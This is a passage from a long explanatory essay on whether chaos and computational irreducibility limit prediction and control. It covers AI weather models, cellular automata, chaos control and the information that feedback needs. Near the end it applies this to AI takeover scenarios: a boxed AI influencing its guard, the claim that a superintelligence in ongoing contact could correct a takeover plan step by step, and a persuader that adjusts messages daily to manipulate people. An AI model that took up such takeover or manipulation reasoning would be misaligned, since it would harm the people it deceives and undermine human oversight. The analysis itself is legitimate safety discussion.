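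So the AI models have learned a system that is smoother and more reversible than the real atmosphere. This makes them better at forecasting large weather systems a week ahead, but a poor guide to how quickly tiny errors grow in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggested that the lack of rapid error growth in AI models might reflect how the atmosphere behaves, but these experiments point to the training data as the cause.

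### Running a model for two years

Some AI models can keep producing realistic weather for years, but this doesn't mean they can predict the actual weather that far ahead. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for two simulated years without new observations. The table gives their results for temperature near the ground. A model "blows up" when its highest or lowest temperature starts to grow exponentially.

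| Model | Days until it blows up | Days until it loses the seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| SFNO | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| DLESyM | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | More than 730 | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

A model can become unstable in one small region, often near the poles, while its large-scale temperatures still follow the seasons. In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability starts with too much energy at small scales, which then spreads to larger ones. Aurora and SFNO instead filter noise out of their inputs. This filtering may help explain why tiny errors often shrink at first in AI models.

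Aurora removes noise so effectively that it produced realistic weather even when Lehmann and colleagues started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with a date in June, temperatures moved toward June's within days. In a long run, then, the date matters more than the starting state, and the models produce plausible weather for the season but don't predict the weather on a particular day. The weather that Aurora and SFNO produced was not unusually close to any one day in the training data, so they were not simply reproducing old records.

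### What forecasters can do in real time

ECMWF began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that its AI model, AIFS, has errors 5% to 15% lower than its physics-based model for most variables. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's latest model improves on the previous version by the equivalent of about six more hours of useful forecast. That gain took a little over a year, roughly twice the traditional pace of about one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. It is still small compared with the jump to 27.5 days that Vonich and Hakim achieved using hindsight.

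Forecasters can already make useful predictions beyond two weeks if they don't try to predict individual days. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a version of AIFS for longer forecasts. The model's third-week forecasts were better than the usual statistics for the season across most of the globe, although its real-time test lasted only six months. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) cites an earlier study of physics-based forecasts, in which the large-scale pattern was predictable for two to three weeks day by day, and for three to four weeks when averaged over longer periods and larger areas. Such averages depend partly on slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models now rival physics-based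 ones at forecasting probabilities about a month ahead.

### Has the limit moved?

AI has brought everyday forecasts closer to the two-week limit, but nobody has shown that the limit has moved. The conventional estimate could still be wrong by several days, because it depends on physics-based models that may misrepresent how errors spread from clouds to large weather systems. To show that the estimate is much too low, someone would have to issue forecasts in advance for at least a year and keep their average ACC above 0.6 at lead times well beyond two weeks.

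The limit also depends on what is being predicted. Two weeks is an estimate for high- and low-pressure systems that are hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. In simulations, tiny errors make the exact pattern of clouds unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. Vonich and Hakim's version of GraphCast has grid points about 110 kilometres apart, so their result would not extend the forecast of a single thunderstorm, even if they are right about large weather systems.

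How much forecasts can still improve before reaching the limit matters as much to the sceptics' argument as the limit itself. Craig and Selz estimate that a perfect model would add one or two days to ECMWF's seven days, and that better starting states would add another four or five. AI models have already achieved much of the gain available from a better model.

Starting states can improve without better instruments. Between 2002 and 2018, ECMWF's forecasts improved by 1.1 days on a stricter version of the ACC test. When ECMWF reran past forecasts with one fixed system, so that only the observations changed, the improvement was 0.3 days. The other 0.8 days came from better models and better ways of combining the observations. Craig and Selz expect most of the remaining gain to also come from combining observations better. A more capable reasoner could therefore nearly double the useful range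 of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, from 7 days to about 13, without exceeding the two-week limit.

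## What is computational irreducibility, and how much of it is proved?

Unlike chaos, computational irreducibility would limit prediction even if the forecaster knew the starting state exactly. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s.

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) claims that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself takes. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any date. Wolfram regards such cases as exceptions and holds that almost no behaviour that seems complex to us can have an easy theory.

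A predictor is also a computation. Wolfram's "principle of computational equivalence" is the hypothesis that nearly every process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as any computer. It hasn't been proved, but if it's true, a predictor has no general advantage over the thing it predicts. In the essay *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram argued on this basis that AI can help people find shortcuts but can't get around irreducibility in general.

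### Rules 30 and 90 by hand

Wolfram's main evidence comes from *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a next colour to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight next colours as a binary number.

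Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, it becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- its left neighbour is black
- the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is black

Here are the first rows of each, starting from one black cell. Each row is centred under the one before.

| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
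| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

For example, the middle cell in row 1 of Rule 30 and both its neighbours are black, so the middle cell turns white in row 2.

Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding the colour of the cell *x* places to the right of the centre in row *n*. If *n* + *x* is odd, the cell is white. If it is even, let *k* = (*n* + *x*)/2. The cell is black exactly when *n*, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere that *k* does. For the cell 40 places to the right in row 1,000, *k* is 520. In binary, 520 is 1000001000 and 1,000 is 1111101000, so the cell is black. Finding this row by row would take about a million updates.

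The shortcut exists because the effects of some starting cells cancel. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) shows this with Rule 102, under which a cell becomes black if either it or its right neighbour is black, but not both. After two steps, the right neighbour has affected the cell twice, and the two effects cancel. The cell's colour then depends only on its own starting colour and that of the cell two places to its right. By the same argument, after 1,024 steps it depends only on its own starting colour and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right.

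In Rule 30, the "or" prevents this kind of cancellation. If a cell is black, its right neighbour has no effect on its next colour. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, compares the two rules starting from two black cells with a white one between them. Rule 90 keeps the middle cell white forever, but Rule 30 doesn't. Condrey proved that under Rule 30, if the start has at least one black cell but not infinitely many, no column settles permanently on one colour.

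The column below the single black cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and looks random. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it had not started to repeat in a billion steps. He offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about the column: whether it ever repeats, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its *n*th cell takes at least *n* steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* (Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler).

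The third question is the one about irreducibility. Running the rule takes about n^2 updates, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any faster method would already be of interest. There is some evidence against one kind of shortcut. A program for Rule 90 can read the binary digits of *k* and *n* from right to left and remember only whether it has found a mismatch, so it needs two internal states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a program of this type for Rule 30's centre column, reading the digits of *n*, would need at least 8,191 states. A different kind of shortcut could still exist. Theorists can't yet prove even that SAT takes n^2 steps, so a proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut may be far off.

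### How irreducibility differs from chaos and NP-hardness

A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. One example is the *logistic map*, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Small errors double at each step on average, but a formula gives the value after *n* steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀).

A forecaster needs about one more binary digit of x₀ for every extra step, but doesn't have to calculate the steps in between. By contrast, when Rule 30 starts from one black cell, the forecaster knows the starting state exactly, but nobody knows a way to skip the steps in between.

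People often confuse computational irreducibility with chaos. The two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from chaos, but *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a 2026 note on the limits of AI, gives it as an example of irreducibility. Computers finish a two-week forecast long before the two weeks are over, so the number of steps isn't the obstacle.

NP-hard problems differ from irreducible processes in how fast the work grows. Running Rule 30 for *n* rows takes polynomial time, so a computer a million times faster can calculate a thousand times as many rows. If the same computer used exhaustive search on an NP-hard problem, it could handle only about 20 more variables. Running an automaton backward can be much harder than running it forward. Condrey cites a 1987 proof that, for one rule of a similar kind, it is NP-complete to decide whether any starting row leads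 to a given pattern after a given number of steps.

### What is proved about Rule 110

The oldest relevant theorem, proved by Alan Turing in 1936, is that the *halting problem* is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof uses the same trick as the time hierarchy theorem, which is to show that any such predictor would be wrong about a program that does the opposite of what is predicted.

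Turing's theorem also applies to Rule 110, under which a cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Small patterns travel across a regular background and collide, and Cook arranged them so that the patterns represent data and the collisions process it. No method can therefore always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear.

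Undecidability concerns behavior over unlimited time. Anyone can find out what Rule 110 does in the first million steps by running it, so the more practical question is whether there is a faster way. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, use the time hierarchy theorem to show that no machine can run every program faster than a good universal computer by more than a small logarithmic factor.

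Cook's construction needed exponentially more steps than the computer it simulated, too many for this result to reveal much about Rule 110. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this means that Rule 110 has no shortcut as good as Rule 90's that works for every starting row. Such a shortcut would let us predict any program in exponentially fewer steps than the program takes.

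This is the firmest support for Wolfram's claim, but it is a worst-case result. The hard starting rows encode a difficult computation, and a typical row may be easier. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines a system as irreducible only if prediction is slow from almost every starting state. Universality alone doesn't establish that, and nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal.

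Neary and Woods also showed that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*. Running the rule solves the prediction problem in polynomial time, and every other problem in P can be translated into it. A parallel computer with one processor for each cell needs *t* rounds to calculate *t* rows. For Rule 90, a polynomial number of processors can find the value of any cell in about log *t* rounds. The class *NC* contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that is at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. If predicting Rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most theorists believe that P and NC differ, but no one has proved it, so a huge parallel speedup for Rule 110 remains possible.

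### Physical systems that can compute

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore proved that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can carry out any computation. The digits of the particle's position serve as memory, and the motion shifts them by stretching and squeezing space. Almost any question about the particle's long-run fate is therefore undecidable, even if its starting position is known exactly. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and two colleagues constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid, in a specially curved space, that can do the same. No method can always determine whether a speck carried by that fluid will ever reach a given region.

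These theorems require a precision that real systems don't have. Quantum mechanics limits the precision of a billiard ball's position to about 5 × 10^-17 metres, so on a table a metre wide the position can store only 16 decimal digits. Noise also destroys the stored digits. In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that, for a broad class of systems, even a little random noise makes the long-run statistics computable. Noise therefore reduces how far ahead the exact state can be forecast, but it removes this kind of undecidability.

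Ordinary computers tolerate noise by representing each bit with a range of physical values and correcting errors. A physical system can therefore be universal despite noise, but engineers have to work hard to build one.

### Can anyone define irreducibility precisely?

Zwirn and Delahaye point out that it is too strict to call a process irreducible only if every program that finds the *n*th state must go through the same states as the process. A program could calculate every row with black and white exchanged, then swap them back at the end. It would save no work, even though it would never produce the true intermediate rows.

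Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible if every program that can find state *n*, for any *n*, must produce an approximate copy of each earlier state along the way. Let T(n) be the time that the best step-by-step simulation takes to reach state *n*. A second program must be able to recover each state from its approximate copy in much less than T(n)/n steps, the average time the simulation spends on one state. They prove that, for such a process, no program can beat the simulation by more than a constant factor.

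They did not prove that any particular process meets it. Their list of candidates includes Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the prime numbers, but the last two don't qualify. Computing 2^1,000,000 by repeated doubling requires writing about 150 billion digits along the way. A computer can instead use 19 squarings and six doublings, which takes far less work with a fast multiplication method. Mathematicians can also find the *n*th prime without listing all the earlier ones, because methods for counting primes skip most of them. Since specialists can misjudge such familiar examples, we should be cautious about calling a process irreducible because it looks complicated.

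### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Physicists rarely want to know the state of every particle. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested whether automata become predictable when one asks for less detail. They gave fuller results in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). For each of the 256 rules, they did the following:

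1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and calculate how each block changes over N steps, given the blocks on either side.
2. Sort the possible blocks into a smaller number of types, ignoring the differences within each type.
3. Check whether the types of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next type of the middle one. If they do, the types follow a simpler rule of their own, and a forecaster can ignore the original cells from then on.
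4. If they don't, try another way of sorting or another block size.

This worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The table gives some of the results, along with one for a larger universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik.

| Automaton | What the coarse version tracks | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, which looks random | Blocks of three black cells | Black regions shrink at a steady rate |
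| Rule 184, a model of cars in one lane | The number of cars in each block of two cells | Jams and stretches of open road move along |
| Rule 110, which is universal | Blocks that read 01010 | They never appear after the start |
| Albert and Culik's automaton, also universal | Three kinds of lasting structure | Nothing changes |
| Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 | None found | None found |

The 16 failures were the four rules in the last row and their variants with left and right, or black and white, exchanged.

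Many of the predictions behind the figure of 240 contain little information, so it is weaker evidence against irreducibility than it seems. Israeli and Goldenfeld call their result for Rule 110 trivial. The one for Rule 146 is exact, but after six steps a block is entirely black only if 15 particular cells were all black at the start. In a random row, that is true of one block in 32,768, so the forecast is almost always "not all black". Rule 184, the traffic rule, is a better example of useful coarse-graining, because a driver wants to know where the jams are, not where each car is, but the rule was fairly simple to begin with.

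Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed on the remaining 16 rules because they lacked computing power, and that larger blocks would work. When they tested thousands of random rules, almost every rule had some pattern that could never appear after the start, once the blocks were large enough. A forecaster can always track such a pattern, as with 01010 in Rule 110.

This can't work for Rule 30, however large the blocks are, because every pattern can appear. You can build a row that leads to any given pattern by choosing its two rightmost cells freely and then working leftward, because at each place one of the two colours gives the required result. The same is true of all 16 holdouts, though for some of them you work from left to right. A more informative coarse version of Rule 30 might exist, but nobody has found one.

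### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram's answer to such results is that irreducible systems contain "pockets of reducibility", particular questions or regions for which there is a shortcut. In Rule 110, for example, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells have the same long-run effect as other blocks, so a forecaster can merge them with those blocks without losing anything that matters later. This saves some work at every step, but the forecaster still has to go through the steps.

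Even Rule 30 has large pockets of reducibility, though the centre column lies outside them. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler describes how each diagonal line of cells parallel to the pattern's right edge repeats forever. The 54th repeats every 4,194,304 rows, so anyone with a list of one full cycle could look up its cell in row one trillion. On the left, measurements of the first 524,288 rows suggest that a band of regular stripes covers about 38% of each row.

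Wolfram therefore agrees with Israeli and Goldenfeld on most of the facts but disagrees with them about what is typical. He sees the pockets of reducibility as exceptions in a mostly irreducible world. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is "not a good measure of physical complexity", since the coarse questions that interest physicists may be easy to answer.

### Do the systems people care about behave like Rule 110?

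Whether we can predict a system's large-scale behavior without tracking every part depends on whether small details average out. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10^25 molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air pressure is easy to predict because no single molecule affects it noticeably. Similar averaging lets AI weather models skip small, fast motions and still forecast large weather systems well. In Rule 110, however, changing one cell can alter a collision and so change the result of a whole computation.

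Computer software is the clearest everyday case of this second kind. A single wrong character can change everything a program does, and programmers often have to run a program to find out what it does. Chess is a less clear case. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a 2024 Google DeepMind network that chooses moves without searching ahead and reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of about 2,900. It was still weaker than Stockfish, the searching program whose evaluations it learned from. The essay takes that gap as a sign that no compact formula can replace search, although the network's rating also shows that a single quick calculation can replace much of it.

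*The Structure of Opacity* also argues that doctors often have to learn a drug's effects by trying it, because there is no shortcut for predicting how the body's feedback loops will respond. There may be no such shortcut, but the failure to predict drug effects is weak evidence for that. Nobody knows all the relevant rules of the body or the exact state of any patient, so missing information could explain the failure without irreducibility.

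We don't know which description fits markets, wars and politics. Sceptics would need to show that the outcomes a planner cares about depend on a long chain of details that never average out. Researchers could test this on detailed simulations, where the rules and the starting state are known. They could train a predictor to forecast who wins or what the price will be, using only 1% of the simulation's computing power. If it stayed accurate as the simulated period got longer, the process would be reducible for that question, however complicated its details were.

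## Can a reasoner control what it cannot predict?

Most reasoners can act on a system as well as forecast it. Someone can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by turning the heating up or down as the temperature changes. A superintelligence might likewise get what it wants from a chaotic system whose course it can't predict.

### The argument over pinball

Heninger used pinball to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. Gwern Branwen replied that Heninger had mistaken a limit on forecasting the ball for a limit on the score. Expert players rarely need to know where the ball will be 12 bounces from now. According to Branwen, the best players can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by fatigue.

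Heninger had already conceded much of this in the conclusion of the pinball essay on AI Impacts. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the chaotic parts of the board because a ball leaving them may fall straight between the flippers. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers release extra balls to restore some chaos.

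Even so, Heninger concluded that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The professionals are a counterexample. They predict one shot at a time, and each shot ends with the ball back under their control, so errors don't build up.

One reader objected that these players avoid the chaos rather than control it. Branwen answered that control usually means avoiding trouble. Other readers suggested adding more flippers or moving the ball with an electromagnet. A reader who sided with Heninger pointed out that any such scheme needs sensors and a way to move the ball, however intelligent the player is.

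Readers of the companion essay by Heninger and Johnson disagreed about whether controlling a system requires predicting it. One proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push can eventually have a huge effect. Another replied that no agent can control a system further than it can predict it.

Branwen is right about the score. But avoiding chaos works in pinball because the designer built a ramp that bypasses the disks. If every route to a high score led through them, the player would have to control the ball there.

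### An old hope for the weather

John von Neumann is often credited with the idea that control can replace prediction, and with the words "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also treats it as Dyson's paraphrase.

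Von Neumann hoped to control the weather. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), his funding application for the first computer weather forecasts listed weather modification as a possible result.

Dyson told the story in a 1988 book as an example of a failed dream. He argued that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another. Two years later, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small pushes can turn chaotic motion into regular motion.

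### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

Their method is easiest to follow on the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r × x(1 − x). If r is 3.9, the values are chaotic, but one value, 2.9/3.9 or about 0.744, reproduces itself. This fixed point is unstable. Each step multiplies a small deviation by about −1.9, so a value slightly too high is followed by one nearly twice as far below.

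Suppose that a controller can measure x at each step and change r by up to 0.1. To hold x at the fixed point, it does the following:

1. Leave r at 3.9 until x happens to come within about 0.01 of 0.744.
2. Measure the deviation d. Without a correction, the next deviation would be about −1.9d.
3. Work out how much r matters. Near the fixed point, raising r by some amount raises the next value by x(1− x), or about 0.19, times that amount.
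4. Raise r by 1.9d/0.19, or about 10d, so that the two effects cancel. If d is 0.01, r goes up by about 0.1.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The cancellation is imperfect because the calculation treats the curve as a straight line. A deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0009 after one step and 0.000007 after two. Without control, it would have grown to 0.019 after one step. Someone who measures x to the nearest 0.001 can forecast it for only about a dozen steps, but they can hold it near 0.744 indefinitely by repeating the measurement.

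*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017), which applies the method to this fixed point, notes that control may not take effect immediately. If the values were spread evenly over their range, the first step would take about 44 rounds on average. A controller that could change r by only 0.01 could still work, but it would have to wait about ten times as long. Noise can also undo the control, as *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* describes. A large enough disturbance knocks x out of the controllable range, and the controller has to wait for x to return.

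Chaos helps the controller. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating patterns, and its own motion brings it close to each of them sooner or later. The controller can then hold the system in any of them with small corrections. With r at 3.9, for example, the controller could instead make x alternate between 0.359 and 0.897. If the system had settled into a stable pattern, small changes to r could only alter that pattern slightly.

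In the same year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to control a real object, a magnetic ribbon that had been swaying chaotically.

### How much information does control need?

The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum amount of feedback that can hold an unstable system steady. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by *a*, and a controller knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in a range of width W. One step later, the range is *a*W wide. A sensor that can send M different messages can divide this range into M parts and report which part contains the deviation, so the uncertainty is now *a*W/M wide. It shrinks only if M is greater than *a*. In bits, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* per step. If several directions are unstable, it needs more than

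log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …,

where the sum includes every growth factor above 1.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that if the sensor chooses from the same number of possible messages at every step, the smallest number that works is the next whole number above *a*. For the logistic map, *a* is 1.9, so two messages are enough, and the sensor only has to report whether x is too high or too low. For pinball, where each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, the controller needs six messages, or an average of about 2.3 bits per bounce if message length can vary.

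Control becomes less precise as feedback becomes coarser. If random disturbances are never larger than B, the error can stay within B/(1 − a/M), where M is the number of possible messages. For the logistic map, two messages hold x to within 20B of the target, while ten hold it to within about 1.2B. Kostina and colleagues also allow for disturbances with no upper limit. Their controller periodically checks whether the system has left the expected range and, if so, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system.

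Forecasting pinball takes as many bits per bounce as controlling it, but the forecaster needs them all at the start. A forecast of 21 bounces, about as far as quantum mechanics allows, requires nearly 49 bits about the ball's initial position, so the forecaster must measure it to a fraction of the width of an atom. A controller can collect those bits a few at a time, because each bounce magnifies differences that were too small to see before. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of only three bounces. But if the same camera measured the ball's motion after every bounce, an electromagnet that could shift the ball's path by about a millimetre before the next bounce could keep it bouncing between two disks for as long as the power stayed on.

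A less specific goal can require even less information. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studied how much feedback is needed to keep a chaotic system inside a region without choosing its path. The lower bound is the system's total instability minus the part that doesn't lead out of the region. In pinball, a player who wants only to keep the ball among the three disks doesn't need to control which of the other two it hits next. That could reduce the required feedback by up to one bit per bounce, to about 1.3 bits. If the system stays in the region by itself, the controller needs no feedback. For example, July in Paris stays warmer than January without any intervention.

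The theorem is exact only for linear systems, where errors grow by the same factor whatever their size. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes holding a state near a target and bringing it there from far away as fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems. For the logistic map, two messages are enough only once x is close to 0.744 and if disturbances stay below about 0.0005.

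### Pendulums, plasmas and spacecraft

A controller can sometimes remove an instability without feedback. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951. The pivot's top speed has to exceed the speed an object would gain by falling the length of the pendulum. For a 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre each way, that takes about 32 vibrations a second. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so errors no longer grow and the controller doesn't have to correct them. In 1993 David Acheson and Tom Mullin made double and triple pendulums stand up in the same way, although a freely swinging double pendulum is a standard example of chaos.

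A tokamak holds a ring of hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but also makes it unstable, and without fast feedback it can hit the wall within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used an AI controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The controller estimates the risk of a tearing instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusts the plasma to keep the risk low. Neither controller predicts the turbulent motion inside the plasma. They control its shape and a few other large-scale properties, which is enough to keep it in place.

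Spacecraft operators can use instability to save fuel. In 1991 the Japanese probe Hiten had too little fuel to enter orbit around the Moon by the usual route. Edward Belbruno and James Miller found a path through a region where the pulls of the Earth and the Sun nearly balance and a small change in speed has a large effect later. The trip took months instead of days, but Hiten reached the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits a point where errors in its path grow by a factor of e about every 23 days. Operators correct its course roughly every three weeks, with speed changes that total only a few metres per second a year.

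Belbruno and Miller needed good forecasts to plan these routes, since they had to know where a small push would send the probe months later. They could make them because errors in spacecraft paths grow slowly and radio tracking is very precise. Branwen argues that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be insensitive at others, so a controller can focus on the sensitive ones. This fits spacecraft but not every chaotic system, since every bounce in Heninger's pinball game is a sensitive point.

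### When control fails

A controller needs a sensor and a way to push on the system. It must be able to affect every unstable direction, but it doesn't need a separate device for each. One motor can balance two poles on the same cart if the poles have different lengths, because they fall at different speeds. If the poles are identical, any movement of the cart affects both in the same way, so no controller can correct a difference between them.

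The controller must also react in time. Suppose that the smallest error it can detect is δ, that it loses control if the error reaches Δ, and that its corrections take effect after a delay τ. With a Lyapunov exponent of λ, the error grows to δ × e^(λτ) during the delay, so control requires

τ < (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

The right-hand side is the formula for how far ahead someone can forecast the system, so a controller needs to predict the system only over its own reaction time. This largely settles the disagreement among Heninger and Johnson's readers. Control depends on prediction, but repeated short forecasts can keep a system on course for as long as the controller keeps observing and correcting it.

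Most people can balance a broomstick on a fingertip but not a pencil. During a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, an error in the broomstick's angle doubles, while an error in the pencil's angle grows about sixfold. In 2009, researchers in Zurich built a machine that reacts fast enough to balance a pencil. Kostina and colleagues proved that a fixed delay doesn't change the minimum number of bits needed to stabilize a linear system, but it multiplies the remaining error. In pinball, a delay of three bounces makes that error 125 times larger, so a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a centimetre, over half the radius of a disk.

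Each unstable direction adds to the information a controller needs. If errors double at each step in 100 directions, the controller needs more than 100 bits per step and a way to push in all 100 directions. A coarse model of the atmosphere that Stéphane Vannitsem and Catherine Nicolis studied in 1997 had about 100 unstable directions, and the real atmosphere must have far more.

One of Heninger and Johnson's readers argues that an opponent with faster feedback can cancel a small push using much less intelligence than was needed to plan the push, unless the push disables the opponent. An opponent can also make decisions at random, so that nobody can predict them even a short time ahead.

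### When is a long forecast worth having?

In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled a decision-maker who has to adapt to a changing environment. Being badly adapted and changing course quickly both carry penalties, so advance knowledge helps. They found that short-range forecasts can still be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjustment is penalized heavily and the distant future is very uncertain, because a decision-maker who can adjust later needs to know less in advance.

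Control without long-range prediction depends on being able to adjust. A shop can change its orders every week, so it needs to predict demand only a few weeks ahead. A city that builds a sea wall has to guess the sea level decades from now, because rebuilding the wall would be so expensive.

This distinction also separates some AI takeover stories from others. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box makes a single remark to its guard. The remark slightly changes the guard's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and the chain of events ends with factories that can kill everyone. Heninger is right that chaos makes this plan ridiculous, because no intelligence could foresee every link in the chain. But an AI that stayed in contact with the world could correct its plan after each step, so chaos doesn't rule out takeover in general. *Applications of Chaos* similarly notes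 that engineers who know a system is chaotic can rule out many solutions and avoid wasting time on them. One such solution is a plan that nobody can correct after it starts.

### Which real aims meet the conditions?

The table gives rough judgements for several aims.

| Aim | Can the controller observe and push? | Can it react in time? | Does anyone push back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fusion plasma in shape | Yes | Yes | No |
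| Keep the Webb telescope in its orbit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep inflation near 2% | Partly | Often | Sometimes |
| Divert a hurricane | It can observe, but not push hard enough | Perhaps | Countries on the new path might |
| Win a war | Partly | Sometimes | Constantly |
| Start a long chain of events with one remark | Only once | No | Anyone who notices |

Weather control works in very simple models. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun showed in 2022 that pushes less than 3% as large as the observation errors can keep Lorenz's three-variable model circling one of its two centres without ever switching to the other. They hope to extend the approach to extreme weather.

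The real atmosphere is much harder to steer. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations become useless after about ten days. An error or a push that doubles every day grows about 1,000-fold in that time, so without better forecasts a controller can't count on much more amplification than that. In computer experiments in the early 2000s, Ross Hoffman and colleagues found changes to the starting conditions that would have moved a hurricane away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The changes included warming some of the air near the storm by almost 2 °C, and nobody has a way to do that over such a large area. AI Impacts counts cloud seeding as partial control of the weather, but notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew.

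It is also hard to tell whether a push worked. Between 1961 and 1971, American researchers seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide, and the winds weakened on about half of the seeding days. Later observations showed that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way. A controller that can't distinguish its own effects from natural changes can't improve its methods, though an accurate enough simulation would help.

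Anyone who learned to control the weather would also face opponents. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann warned that climate control would entangle all nations' affairs more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war did.

Societies are easier to influence in some ways, because people respond to words, money and laws. Central banks try to keep inflation near a target without predicting individual prices. They measure inflation every month and change interest rates when it strays. But the full effect of a rate change can take more than a year, and US inflation reached 9% in 2022 before it fell. Causing a particular event decades from now, such as a certain person's election, would be far harder than keeping an average within a range.

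The same reasoning weakens one of Heninger's reassurances about manipulation. In AI Impacts, Heninger argues that a superintelligence can't simulate someone's brain accurately enough to test thousands of messages on the copy and pick the most persuasive. But a persuader who talks to someone every day can watch how they respond and adjust the next message, as human fraudsters do. A reader of Heninger and Johnson suggests that if such influence needs constant renewal, people might be able to escape it with a retreat in the countryside. That would protect them only if they noticed the influence and could get away.

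## If the limits bind everyone, can one reasoner still far outdo another?

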